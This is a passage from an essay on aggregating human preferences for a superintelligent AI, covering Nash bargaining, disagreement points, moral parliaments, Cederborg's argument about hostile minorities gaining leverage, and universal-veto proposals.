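She tests the method on a group of n selfish people and one person she calls a psychopath, who wants nobody to exist. An outcome specifies who exists. A selfish person's utility is 1 if they exist and 0 otherwise, and the psychopath's utility is minus the number of people who exist. Nobody objects to the psychopath's wish not to exist, so the bargain concerns only the probability p that each selfish person exists.

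With one selfish person and one psychopath, the solution without the selfish person is an empty world, so the selfish person's fallback is 0. Without the psychopath, the selfish person exists for certain, so the psychopath's fallback is −1. If the selfish person exists with probability p, the gains over these fallbacks are p for the selfish person and 1 − p for the psychopath. The product of the gains is largest when p is 1/2.

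With two selfish people, each again has a fallback of 0. Without the psychopath, both would exist, which gives the psychopath −2. Without one of the selfish people, the other would exist half the time, as in the case already solved, which gives the psychopath −1/2. The psychopath's fallback is the lower number, −2. If each selfish person exists with probability p, the product is p × p × (2 − 2p), which is largest when p is 2/3.

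In general, the product is pⁿ(n − np), which is largest when each selfish person exists with probability p = n/(n + 1). The psychopath therefore gets fewer than one expected death, however large the population. Among eight billion people, each would run a risk of about one in eight billion. This is much better than the empty-world disagreement point, which would let the psychopath remove everyone.

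The protection weakens quickly if several people want everyone gone. The same steps show that, with n selfish people, adding an m-th such psychopath multiplies each selfish person's chance of existing by n/(n + m). With one selfish person, a second psychopath reduces that chance from 1/2 to 1/6. This happens because each new psychopath's fallback is the compromise the others would have reached without them, and the bargain moves further from there. Among eight billion selfish people, about 105,000 psychopaths, or about one person in 76,000, would be enough to halve everyone's chance of existing.

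A commenter on the proposal worried that it treats making people disappear as acceptable. Kosoy replied that this outcome is among the options, but the method selects it only if enough people want it strongly enough. She agreed that it might be better to give little weight to people's wishes about how others should live.

The commenter also compared the method with the Shapley value, which assigns each member of a group a share based on what they add to its possible subgroups. Kosoy pointed out that the Shapley value requires utility that people can pass to one another like money, while her method does not.

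It is also hard to say what the world would be like if a person did not exist, especially if that person has children. Kosoy therefore suggested a variant in which everyone exists but the AI ignores the omitted person's preferences. This allows fallbacks that are worse than death for the omitted person, since the others might want that person to suffer. She argued that the method would still give nobody a new incentive to threaten harm.

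The choice of version affects the numbers. Kosoy notes that the result improves if people care about the survival of the whole group except the psychopath, not just their own. For two such people, her formula gives each a 5/6 chance of existing. This is correct for the variant, but the chance is 3/4 in the original version, where the omitted person does not exist.

Under the variant, an AI serving only Ana and Ben would choose R, one serving Ana and Chloe would choose P, and one serving Ben and Chloe would toss a coin between Q and R. The resulting fallbacks are 7 for Ana, 1 for Ben and −4 for Chloe. Nash's rule then selects a lottery with about a 42% chance of P and a 58% chance of R, which gives Chloe an expected utility of −1.9. Kosoy's method limits what one extreme person can obtain, but it doesn't stop an ordinary majority from making someone worse off than under the status quo.

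Working out the answer for humanity would also be a huge task. Unless many people have the same preferences, the method has to solve a separate bargain for every possible subgroup.

### What moral theories have in common with people

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt face the same choice when they apply Nash's rule to moral theories. Because the bargaining is only a metaphor, they think there is no fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. They propose picking whichever disagreement point makes the rule give sensible advice. Their candidates include the worst available result for each theory, a random draw that selects one theory to follow, each with its own probability, and an outside standard such as doing nothing.

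In one example, Abdullah has to fund one of four charitable projects. He is torn between a theory that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans.

| Project | Value if all animals count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research on rats | −50 | 0 |

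Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think the application for the rat experiments should make no difference, because nobody would choose them. But it can make a difference if the disagreement point is the worst result for each theory among all four projects. Suppose Abdullah gives the theories equal probability. Without the rat experiments, the fallbacks are 10 and 0, and Nash's rule selects disease eradication. With them, the fallback of the theory that counts all animals drops to −50. The gains are then 60 and 10 from cash and 65 and 9 from eradication, so the rule selects cash, by 600 to 585. Adding an option that nobody supports has weakened the bargaining position of the theory on which that option is terrible. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would avoid this by taking the worst results only among undominated options. But in the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe, this adjustment excludes S and makes Chloe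 worse off.

They also examine fanaticism, in which a theory that is almost certainly false decides what to do. Suppose a theory with a probability of 99% slightly prefers x to y, while a theory with a probability of 1% prefers y and ranks disagreement about as low as x. If the likely theory would lose 1,000 times as much by going from y to disagreement as by going from x to y, Nash's rule selects y for certain. If it would lose only ten times as much, x gets a chance of about 89%. A theory can demand more when it would lose less from disagreement, and so could one dissenter among a hundred people, since the exponents work in the same way.

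Researchers at Rethink Priorities, which studies how to do the most good, found similar problems in practice. They built a "moral parliament" tool in which different worldviews divide a budget, with Nash bargaining as one of the methods. One of the builders reported that the results were very sensitive to the default, that true bargains were rare under plausible defaults, and that anyone happy with the default had disproportionate power.

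When the disagreement point let each worldview spend its own share of the budget, there were no good compromises, because each worldview already had a project that suited it well. Setting the disagreement point at a neutral zero made compromises possible, but many worldviews would have preferred their own share of the money.

The builder gave a numerical example with two worldviews, in which the option with the larger product of gains wins. Measured from the status quo, option A gives them gains of 2 and 10, and option B gives them 4 and 6, so B wins by 24 to 20. The example then changes the default to the worst possible world, which is 10,000 worse than the status quo for the first worldview but only 2 worse for the second. The gains become 10,002 and 12 from A, and 10,004 and 8 from B, so A wins by about 120,000 to 80,000. The first worldview's preference for B now makes almost no difference,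 because it has so much to lose from disagreement.

A supporter of bargaining over everyone's values replied that any workable default would probably mean sacrificing somebody or some desirable property. Dropping the requirement that everyone do at least as well as under the default would avoid some of this problem, but then some people would have no reason to take part.

The result also depends on which decisions the bargain covers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person to save two, and whether to give money to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. One theory gives most weight to the decision about money, and the other to the decision about killing. If Jenny treats the two decisions as separate bargains, under Nash's rule she tosses a coin for each, and both theories get an expected score of 0 on the paper's scales. If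 she treats them as one bargain, she can follow each theory on the decision to which it gives more weight, and both score 9. Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that a person should bargain over whatever plans they can decide on at the time, which here includes both decisions. A superintelligence could presumably include far more in one bargain than Jenny can.

In a 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one way of adding up theories' scores, partly because of this dependence on scope. The version they published in 2024 is more favourable. As Kaczmarek and colleagues quote it, bargaining is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

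The arithmetic of bargaining among moral theories also works for people, but the freedom to choose a convenient disagreement point does not carry over. Unlike moral theories, people have property to lose, can make threats in advance and have grounds to complain if their fallback is low. Someone trying to settle their own moral doubts can reasonably adjust the disagreement point until the advice looks right, but designers who did this for humanity would be deciding how much each person gets.

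### Does a fair disagreement point require comparing people?

Nash's rule does not require comparing different people's utilities, but a designer who can choose the disagreement point freely can make the rule select any option that some positively weighted sum would select. The designer sets each person's fallback at their utility from the desired option minus an amount inversely proportional to their weight. With equal weights, this amount is the same for everyone. In the example, subtracting 1 from everyone's utility under R gives fallbacks of 8, 8 and −5, and Nash's rule then selects R, as the plain sum does. Choosing these fallbacks amounts to choosing the weights that Harsanyi's theorem left open.

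Designers can avoid such choices by describing the disagreement point in physical terms. They don't need to measure anyone's utility to identify the status quo, an equal division of land, or a world without a certain person. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider it an advantage of their method that it divides money among theories without comparing how much value each theory assigns to an option.

Such a starting point is hard to justify as fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that utility data alone cannot even identify an equal division of resources, so the designers need facts about goods that Nash's framework omits. They also have to decide what counts as a resource. If one person needs a wheelchair to get around and another doesn't, equal money doesn't give them equal means. To correct for this, the designers must judge how well each person can live with what they have.

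Roemer (1986) showed how far such corrections might lead. Using a very broad idea of what a resource is, he listed conditions that any method of equalising resources should meet. He proved that, over a wide enough range of economies, only equalising people's utilities meets them all. That requires a full comparison between people, although Roemer set out to compare only their resources. *Equality of Resources and Equality* (1986), a reply to a companion paper by Roemer, argues that the axioms he uses there rely on welfare less heavily than he suggests. A designer could stop at a narrower idea of resources, but would then have to defend leaving some disadvantages uncorrected.

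A fair disagreement point may still require less comparison between people than a utilitarian sum does. Judging that nobody starts out much worse off than anybody else means comparing people at one point, while a sum needs an exchange rate between their gains and losses in every case. Rough agreement about hunger, pain and freedom might be enough to judge the starting point, but not to calculate the sum. Kosoy's method avoids even the rough comparison, because it applies the same procedure to everyone regardless of how well off they are. But that procedure can give people very unequal fallbacks, and objecting to that inequality requires comparing them.

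## The bargaining power of people who want others harmed

The disagreement point could also be a lottery that picks one participant to decide everything. This random-dictator baseline gives each person an equal chance of getting their way, and nobody has to forecast what would happen without the AI. The 2010 proposal to let AIs negotiate before a random draw relied on this baseline. The baseline also came into work on CEV from a method for people who are unsure which moral theory is true.

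### A parliament that expects a lottery

In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) suggested that a person unsure which moral theory is right imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. Bostrom, who was developing the idea with his colleague Toby Ord, proposed that the delegates act as if an option with 30% of the votes had a 30% chance of winning, without knowing that the option with the most votes always wins. Otherwise, the delegates for a theory with just over half of the seats could ignore all the others. Under this rule, someone who gives egoism a probability of 90% and utilitarianism 10% would live mostly selfishly, but might donate part of their income to research on risks to humanity's survival.

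Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, explain why the imagined lottery encourages compromise. In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and prefer the pie, which she would enjoy most. The other 60 strongly object to the pie, and ten of them object just as strongly to the clams. Each vote for a dish seems to give it another 1% chance, so the objectors have a reason to offer something in return for each vote. Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on the curry, which few rank first but none strongly opposes.

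Arbital's article on CEV applies the model to people instead of theories, giving each person's extrapolated volition a delegate. This is why Yudkowsky expects a small group that strongly objects to animal cruelty to be able to stop it. If the delegates make no deals, each votes for what their person likes best, so the expected result is the random-dictator baseline.

This baseline protects minorities from a bare majority. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Thomas Cederborg (2025) imagines that 51% of people agree about everything and would find it mildly pleasant if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. The following utilities fit his example.

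| Outcome | Each of the 51% | Each of the 49% |
|---|---|---|
| Majority's plan with persecution | 10 | −100 |
| Majority's plan without persecution | 9.9 | 5 |
| Minority's plan | 0 | 10 |

If the majority simply wins, it chooses persecution for an extra 0.1 per member. If its members expect a lottery and make no deal, their expected value is only 0.51 × 10 = 5.1, because the minority's plan may win. If they drop the persecution in return for the minority's votes, they get 9.9.

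The minority is still in a weak position. Without a deal, each of its members expects 0.49 × 10 − 0.51 × 100 = −46.1, so they would accept considerable persecution if the majority insisted on it. This majority hardly cares about it, but other people might care a lot.

### Cederborg's argument

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Cederborg had already argued that the baseline gives enormous influence to a few people with hostile preferences, meaning sincere wishes that other people fare badly. He assumes that every delegate represents one person perfectly. He also assumes that the parliament votes only once, on which AI to build next, since a series of separate votes could lead to circular choices. The argument has five premises:

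1. A tiny group of fanatics believes that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the greatest punishment an AI could inflict. This is a moral conviction and not a tactic.
2. The fanatics would give up a small chance of the greatest punishment for a large chance of a lesser one.
3. Whatever the lesser punishment is, a superintelligence could devise something far worse.
4. Most other people would rather accept the lesser punishment than face even a small chance of the greatest.
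5. All the delegates act as if a lottery will settle the vote.

Under the fifth premise, each vote for the greatest punishment counts as a real chance that it will happen. The fanatics' delegates will cast those votes unless most of the other delegates support the lesser punishment. The others agree because this is the best deal available to them. Even the lesser punishment can be horrific. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments these minds for 10¹⁵ years.

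The other delegates could easily outvote the fanatics by uniting behind any one plan. They make the concession only because the model requires them to reason as if the lottery would take place, though it never does.

They may not stay united either. In a variant Cederborg gives in the discussion of his post, half of the heretics are willing to convert, and the fanatics offer to spare them if they vote to punish the other half. The converts can rule out their own punishment only by accepting, so he expects them to.

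Someone who wants everyone else to suffer may agree to drop that demand in return for extra resources, or for more say over distant galaxies. The worse the suffering this person wants, the more the others will give up to prevent it.

Newberry and Ord argued that a moral theory can't gain overall influence by treating more decisions as high-stakes, because it has a fixed number of delegates. Cederborg's fanatics also have a fixed number of delegates, but their influence comes from how much everyone else has at stake. He accepts that this rarely matters when one person weighs several moral theories, since it would be surprising if one theory valued outcomes for being bad by another's standards. But among billions of people, some are certain to want others to suffer.

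### Yudkowsky's numbers

In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky restated the problem in numbers. Suppose 1% of people would, if they could, create hell for everyone but themselves, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the other 99%, heaven has a utility of 1, a future worth nothing has 0, and hell has −100. If they get heaven whenever the lottery picks one of them, their expected utility is

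0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

The other 99% are therefore better off with a future worth nothing to them than with the lottery, so they would do better to agree even if the hostile 1% demanded that all resources serve their own purposes. In general, if the hostile share of the population is p, this happens when hell is more than (1 − p)/p times as bad as heaven is good.

The problem arises even without vast suffering. A reviewer of Cederborg's post suggested an example with five people, one of them a sadist, and two goods, cake and spanking. By the same formula, the other four would give up all their cake once a spanking is more than four times as bad as cake is good.

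This calculation gives the most that people would concede, which may be more than they have to. A deal that makes a small concession to the hostile group could also be better for both sides than the lottery. The parliamentary model doesn't specify exactly which of these deals to choose, but Nash's rule does. Suppose there are 99 ordinary people and one hostile person, who values hell for the others at 1, control of all resources for harmless purposes at 0.5, and the others' heaven at 0. If they can divide resources in any proportion, and each person's utility is linear in the shares, Nash's rule of maximising the product of all 100 people's gains gives these results.

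| Utility of hell for an ordinary person | Ordinary person's fallback | Hostile person's share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.89 | 2% |
| −100 | −0.01 | 3% |
| −1,000 | −9.01 | 12% |
| −10,000 | −99.01 | 100% |

With Yudkowsky's figures, Nash's rule gives the hostile person three times an equal share, far less than the whole future. But the share grows with the severity of the harm, even though the hostile person's own utilities are the same in every row. Cederborg's third premise puts no limit on that severity, so his conclusion holds under Nash's rule too.

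Yudkowsky agreed that the objection was more than enough reason not to start from a random-dictator baseline. He added that anyone who can't reliably see the point, "potentially including Eliezer", is not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

### Threats and sincere hostility

A person who makes a threat wants to carry it out only to influence others, but the fanatics would punish heretics even if nobody conceded anything to them. A firm policy of ignoring threats removes the reason to make them, but it doesn't change a preference for harming others.

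Under the random-dictator baseline, threatening others only for gain doesn't lower anybody's fallback, because the person making the threat would, as dictator, just take what they wanted. The baseline fails when a person's favourite outcome is terrible for others, whether they want the harm for its own sake or, as Yudkowsky points out, want something else that happens to cause it.

Much of bargaining theory rewards threats to harm others. In Nash's 1953 threat game, each player chooses what they will do if talks fail. If the players can pay each other money, lowering the other player's fallback payoff by a dollar helps a player as much as raising their own by a dollar. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* explains that each player therefore chooses the action that maximizes their own fallback payoff minus the other player's, even if they would regret that action if talks failed.

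Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction, to remove most of this reward. In the simplest case, one player acts and the other can only pay. Suppose Emil has three possible actions, with these values in dollars.

| Emil's action | Dora | Emil |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 100 | 20 |
| Please himself | 0 | 40 |
| Sabotage | −60 | 30 |

In the threat game, Emil names sabotage as his fallback, and an equal split of the surplus gives him $105 and Dora $15. Under the ROSE value, Dora pays him just enough to make cooperating as good for him as doing what he likes best, which leaves him with $40 and her with $80. The option of sabotage doesn't affect this split, because Emil would never choose it for its own sake.

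When both players can act, the ROSE value is an average over the two orders in which they might move. The first player commits to an action, assuming the second will respond in their own interest, and compensates the second just enough to choose the response that produces the most total utility. The second player can propose an even better joint plan, guarantee the first what they would have had, and keep the rest. If one player gets a button that destroys some of the other's utility whatever else happens, the result doesn't change. A threat to punish only certain responses can still be rewarded, but the reward depends on what the threatener gains by it, not on how much it hurts the other player.

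A hostile preference counts for what it is worth to the person who has it. If Emil enjoyed sabotage enough to value it at $45, Dora would have to leave him with $45 instead of $40. His enjoyment would cost her $5, however much the sabotage would hurt her. The random-dictator baseline lacks this kind of limit, which depends on measuring both people's gains in money.

Without money, the method derives an exchange rate from each possible agreement and checks whether the agreement is fair at that rate. Several agreements may pass, so the players must then bargain over which to adopt. Diffractor suggested applying the method again to that choice, expecting each round to narrow the options. A commenter objected that this only moves the dispute to another level, where an obstinate player could still threaten to wreck everything over a tiny difference. Diffractor had not proved that the rounds work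 as hoped and was unsure how to extend the idea beyond two players.

All of these agreements are at least as good for both players as a coin toss over who decides, with the loser free to walk away. If walking away is bad enough, the option to leave doesn't protect the loser, and the guarantee is again only the random-dictator baseline.

### Would reflection remove the problem?

A commenter on Cederborg's post guessed that nobody's extrapolated volition would be fanatical, because people who advocate eternal torture are confused and would give up the idea on reflection. This may be true of hatred that rests on false beliefs, but it is less clear for a moral principle, such as the idea that heretics deserve eternal torture. Cederborg notes in a comment on *Managing risks while trying to do good* that this idea has been common in many cultures and periods.

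Extrapolation might also create hostile preferences. Cederborg describes two animal rights activists, Todd and Jeff, who seem alike in any political discussion. Todd opposes all suffering, while Jeff cares more about moral purity and assumes that everyone would agree with him if they knew about factory farming. Through extrapolation, Jeff would learn that most people would still eat meat after full information and reflection, and he would conclude that they deserve punishment. A parliament with a random-dictator baseline would then give one Jeff more power than many Todds.

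Whoever still wants to hurt others the most after reflecting has the strongest bargaining position. Reflection would therefore have to remove severe hostility from nearly everyone, with fewer exceptions the worse the harm could be.

### Are such people too few to matter?

If one person in a million is hostile, the others would trade away their whole future only if hell were about a million times as bad as heaven is good. One critic in the discussion compared the argument to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger extracts money by describing a huge but very improbable outcome. The critic argued that human preferences have limits, so the lesser punishment would be about as bad as the greatest, and nobody would accept the lesser one for certain to avoid a small chance of the greatest.

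Cederborg replied that a share of one in 100 or one in 1,000 is too large for the comparison. He agreed that the fanatics could not obtain a lesser punishment if it were already close to the worst possible, but he expects that a superintelligence will always find something much worse than anything a human can comprehend. Either way, limits on utility would not defeat Yudkowsky's version, because its worst outcome is only −100 and the hostile 1% ask for resources instead of a lesser punishment.

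The commenter who expected reflection to cure fanaticism also suggested that minds designed for well-being might be capable of happiness as intense as their suffering. If hell were only as bad as heaven is good, the others' fallback in Yudkowsky's example would be 0.98, and they would concede at most 2% of heaven, which would largely solve the problem. But the commenter was not very confident in this suggestion. The people whose delegates would bargain are also evolved beings, which the commenter thought can suffer far more intensely than they can enjoy themselves.

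### Could designers change the rules?

Designers could exclude fanatics. The same commenter thought this would be acceptable because fanatics are so unpopular, but conceded that excluding anyone makes it harder to agree on the AI's goal and might lead to war over it. Cederborg answered that whichever remaining participants most wanted to hurt others would then have the advantage.

Another option is to drop the lottery, so that the delegates know the largest bloc will win. This stops a tiny group, but Cederborg points out that any majority that votes together, however narrow, could then do whatever it liked to everyone else. The 51% in his example would carry out the persecution. In ordinary politics, a majority that barely cares about persecuting half the population would not risk a civil war over it, but a superintelligence could do it without effort or risk.

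The earlier alternatives to a lottery, such as the status quo, also have faults. Designers could instead keep the lottery and add a form of veto, either by allowing only plans that leave nobody worse off or by discounting people's wishes about how others fare.

### How a sum treats the same people

Summing utilities gives a small hostile minority much less power. Suppose the utilities of the 99 ordinary people and the one hostile person are comparable, with hell at −100. Heaven for the 99 totals 99, giving all resources to the hostile person totals 0.5, and hell totals −9,899. Making hell worse only lowers its total, so the hostile person gains no leverage. To win the resources, this person would have to value them at more than 99.

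Maximising the sum would also rule out persecuting the 49%, because their losses far exceed the majority's gains. But it wouldn't rule out all persecution. If 99 people each gain 1 from tormenting somebody who loses 90, the torment raises the sum by 9.

These results assume that utilities are already comparable. Some methods of making them comparable, such as the 0-to-1 scale described earlier, restore the hostile person's power. If hell is −1,000, an ordinary person's scaled utility is 1 for heaven and about 0.999 for a future worth nothing. If the AI gives everything to the hostile person, the other 99 people lose a total of about 0.1 and the hostile person gains 0.5, so the sum of utilities increases. The AI would never choose hell, but including it in the scale makes the differences between other outcomes look small.

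Another method rescales each person's utilities to have the same variance, a measure of how widely they are spread across the options. Newberry and Ord report that Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues found this the most promising way to put different moral theories on an equal footing. Cederborg shows what could happen if an AI applied it to people and one of them had extremely spiky preferences, giving the highest utility to exactly one option and the lowest to all the others.

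With N options, this person's utilities are nearly all the same. Scaling them to a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 1 stretches the gap between the favourite and the rest to about √N. For an ordinary person who finds half of the options close to the best and half close to the worst, the gap is only about 2. The person with a single favourite therefore outweighs about √N/2 ordinary people, and would outweigh eight billion of them if there were about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options.

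A superintelligence would have far more options than that. Cederborg considers successor AIs that differ only in how many votes, from 0 to 10²⁰, each person's delegate receives. Varying the votes of just two delegates gives about 10⁴⁰ designs. The person with spiky preferences doesn't have to hate anyone, but if their one favourite outcome is the worst possible outcome for everyone else, the AI will choose it.

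## A veto for every person

A universal veto would rule out the worst outcomes of these bargains and sums, because the people hurt by those outcomes could refuse them. Under this rule, the AI may leave the disagreement point only if every person, as extrapolated, consents to the new option. A person consents if the option is at least as good for them as the disagreement point.

In the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe, with the status quo S as the disagreement point, Chloe vetoes R because it would leave her at −4. Under the Pareto-only ranking, the AI could have chosen R despite her objection. Nobody vetoes P or Q, so the AI needs a second rule to choose between them. The plain sum and Nash's rule would both choose Q, though Ana would prefer a rule that chose P.

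How well the veto protects Chloe depends on her fallback. If her utility at the disagreement point were −5 instead of 0, she could no longer veto R, even though R would be just as bad for her. Maximizing the plain sum would then select R.

### The case for unanimity

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell made the classic case for unanimity in an 1896 essay on taxation. Thomas (2023), in *Knut Wicksell*, traces it to his wish that nobody have to pay more for a public service than it is worth to them. Wicksell wanted parliament to consider the benefits of each project together with the taxes that would pay for it. He argued that if a project is worth more than it costs, some division of the cost leaves everybody better off, so everybody can approve it. He concluded that a project isn't worth its cost if no division gets everyone's approval.

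Suppose a bridge costs 9 and is worth 6, 4 and 2 to three residents. Equal taxes of 3 would leave the third resident worse off by 1, and that resident would refuse. Taxes of 4.5, 3 and 1.5 would benefit all three. If the bridge were worth only 8 in total, no division of the cost could benefit all three.

By the same reasoning, R could avoid a veto. If utility could pass from one person to another like money, Ana could give Chloe 3 and Ben could give her 4. Their utilities would then be 6, 5 and 3, and all three would prefer R with these transfers to Q. When compensation is this easy, giving everyone a veto can lead to the plan with the highest total utility while protecting the people that plan would otherwise hurt.

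Harstad (2008), in *Strategic Delegation and Voting Rules*, reached a similar result in a model of districts that vote on a shared project and can pay each other. If the districts vote for themselves, only a unanimity rule, or one very close to it, leads them to adopt the project exactly when its total benefits exceed its costs. Under weaker requirements, the majority ignores the minority's losses and adopts too many projects. But if districts vote through representatives, a high threshold gives each district a reason to choose someone less keen on the project than its voters, because a reluctant representative gets better terms. Too few projects then pass. People would not have this incentive if an AI read their preferences directly, because they would not choose representatives.

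Wicksell himself was willing to accept approximate unanimity, meaning a large majority such as seven eighths. Filoso (2026) explains in *The Impossible Unanimity* that Wicksell did so because one refusal could block what nearly everyone wanted, and because people could use a veto for blackmail.

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock weighed this danger against the protection a veto gives (see the chapter "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions", available on Econlib). They imagined a person choosing a voting rule without knowing which side they will be on in later votes. External costs, the losses that other people's decisions impose on this person, fall as the rule requires more people to agree and reach zero at unanimity. Decision costs, the time and effort of reaching agreement, rise steeply near unanimity.

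If a proposal needs 60 votes out of 100, its supporters can replace anyone who asks for too much, but if it needs all 100, they can't replace anyone, and each voter can try to take the whole gain. Buchanan and Tullock expected the most stubborn voters to do best under unanimity and large groups almost never to agree, so they concluded that the best rule for most purposes requires less than unanimous support. In the next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity* (Econlib), they add that a rational person would always support unanimity if reaching decisions took no time or effort.

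They also thought that people would accept spending a lot of time and effort on reaching agreement where a vote could take away their basic rights or property. Their example is a change to the permitted use of land, which may need nearly all the neighbours to agree. A superintelligence's plan for the whole world could harm a person far more than a neighbour's building could, which strengthens the case for requiring nearly everyone's consent.

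### The costs of inaction

Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, objected that inaction also harms people. If every change needs everyone's consent, the owner of 27 fur coats may keep the 27th even when giving it up would feed somebody's sick child. That arrangement continues even if the child's parents never agreed to it. Rae concluded that a universal right of consent is impossible, because if one person accepts only a change and another accepts only the status quo, one of them must live with an outcome they rejected.

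Cebula and Kafoglis (1982), in *In Search of Optimum "Relative Unanimity"*, cite a similar argument by James Fishkin, that deprivations a government fails to prevent can be as terrible as those it imposes. They tried to settle the dispute with a model in which raising the required share of votes increases both the benefits to the group and the losses from blocked decisions. A simple majority is best if the losses always rise faster, as Rae believed, and unanimity is best if the benefits always rise faster. Otherwise the best threshold may lie in between. Cebula and Kafoglis thought this last case most plausible but had no measurements to support it.

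Wicksell's argument about compensation may be stronger for a superintelligence than for a parliament. A machine that could make food and medicine very cheap could feed and treat the child without touching the coats. But some people would lose something the machine couldn't replace. Someone who enjoys being richer than the neighbours would be worse off if they caught up, and a slaveholder could demand a high price for consenting to abolition.

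Filoso describes how Wicksell ran into this problem and never resolved it. Wicksell thought that consent leads to just results only if people's starting positions are just, since "it would be absurd to speak of a just part of an unjust whole". But making those positions just would mean taking something from the rich, who could block this under a unanimity rule.

The economist Murray Rothbard, quoted in the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, called the unanimity rule a fallacious support for whatever the status quo happens to be. A contributor to Liberty Fund's online discussion *Liberty Matters* (2013) defended Buchanan against this kind of criticism, arguing that he started from the status quo for the purposes of analysis and gave it no moral weight. This defence works better for a theorist than for the designers of an AI, because if they make the status quo the disagreement point, people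 who benefit from it can protect their advantages whatever the designers think of it.

A unanimity rule doesn't have to favour the status quo, though. Rae notes that Wicksell required unanimity to continue public spending as well as to increase it. Without agreement, the spending would stop, so the disagreement point was a world without it.

### Costs that extrapolation could remove

Extrapolation would remove some of the decision costs that worried Buchanan and Tullock. Nobody would block a plan because they had misunderstood it, and an AI that could predict everyone's answer would not need long negotiations. But real conflicts would remain, such as the one over R, which benefits Ana and Ben at Chloe's expense however well all three understand it.

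People might still be able to hold out for a larger share, depending on how the AI establishes consent. If each person's extrapolated volition can refuse a proposal for any reason, Chloe could refuse P in the hope of getting Q, even though P is better for her than S. Ana could refuse Q in the hope of getting P. If neither gives way, both end up with S. Better information might not prevent this, because each would also know how much the other stood to lose.

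The AI could instead count a person as consenting to a plan if it would give them at least as much utility as the disagreement point. Nobody could then refuse an acceptable plan to get a better one. But Ana would still want a second rule that chose P, while Ben and Chloe would want one that chose Q. If each of them could also veto the choice of this second rule, they could hold out in the same way.

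Another solution, suggested by Buchanan and quoted by Cebula and Kafoglis, is to require nearly everyone's support for a proposal but let no single vote block it. People would then have little reason to hold out, but Chloe would lose the power to block a plan that really hurt her.

### The chance that nobody objects

Suppose each of n people independently has a probability p of objecting to a plan. The chance that nobody objects is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. For 8 billion people, this gives the following results.

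| Chance that a given person objects | Average number of objectors | Chance that the plan passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.08 | 92% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 | 45% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ |

Rae used the same formula for the chance that none of n citizens suffers harm. With 1,000 citizens and a 1% risk for each, that chance is about one in 23,000. It approaches zero as the population grows, however small each citizen's risk.

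A superintelligence could propose more than one plan. If each person had a one-in-a-billion chance of objecting to each new plan, it would take about 3,000 attempts on average to find one that nobody vetoed. But this assumes that objections to different plans are independent, and a single person who objected to every plan would block them all.

When people's objections are correlated, a veto is less likely. If humanity consisted of 8 million groups of 1,000 people whose members always agreed, and each group independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of objecting, a plan would pass about 99% of the time.

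An AI would also design its plans to win people's consent by compensating those who would otherwise be worse off. The universal veto could therefore still work if compensation could resolve everyone's objections.

### Fair Pareto improvements

The AI researcher David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, proposed a form of universal veto in the discussion of his 2023 post *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*. The post outlines a way to use powerful AI for limited tasks under strict mathematical guarantees, and argues that any project powerful enough to change the world's course should be "as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens". He suggested using Nash's rule to find such a project, with the random-dictator baseline as the disagreement point.

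After Cederborg raised his objection to this baseline, davidad clarified that the randomly chosen person could choose only among Pareto improvements over a world without superintelligence. Hurting heretics would make them worse off than in that world, so nobody could order it.

The proposal therefore uses two baselines. The world without superintelligence determines which plans people can block, and the random draw sets the starting point for bargaining over the remaining plans. In the example, suppose S is the world without superintelligence and the AI may use only plans that pass the veto. Ana would choose P, while Ben and Chloe would choose Q, so the draw gives P a one-third chance and Q two-thirds. Any change to these odds would hurt somebody, so bargaining leaves them the same.

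Cederborg answered that, among billions of people, the veto would leave no permissible plan. He imagined two people who believe that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics and that an AI that neglects this duty is worse than no AI. They disagree about who the heretics are, but everyone is a heretic to at least one of them. If a plan improves anyone's life, one of the two blocks it because it benefits a heretic. People who object to being punished block any plan that punishes them.

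In an even simpler conflict, Bob insists that the AI punish Dave, and Dave refuses to accept the punishment. One of them will object whatever the AI does. Bob would object even to an AI that did nothing, because he would prefer that nobody had built it.

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg concludes that, for a large group of people, no possible action by a powerful AI is a Pareto improvement. He therefore calls the proposal incoherent. This seems too strong, since the rule might imply that nobody should build the AI. But once the AI exists, not building it is no longer an option, and the rule doesn't specify what the AI should do.

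### Answers to Cederborg

One commenter thought that hostile people would usually accept compensation. Suppose a machine can make 20 cakes for ten people. Nine just want cake. The tenth also wants cake, but resents each cake another person gets as much as that person enjoys it. If the tenth person gets 11 cakes and the others get one each, the tenth gains 11 − 9 = 2 and each of the others gains 1. Everyone consents, although the hostile person gets more than half the cakes.

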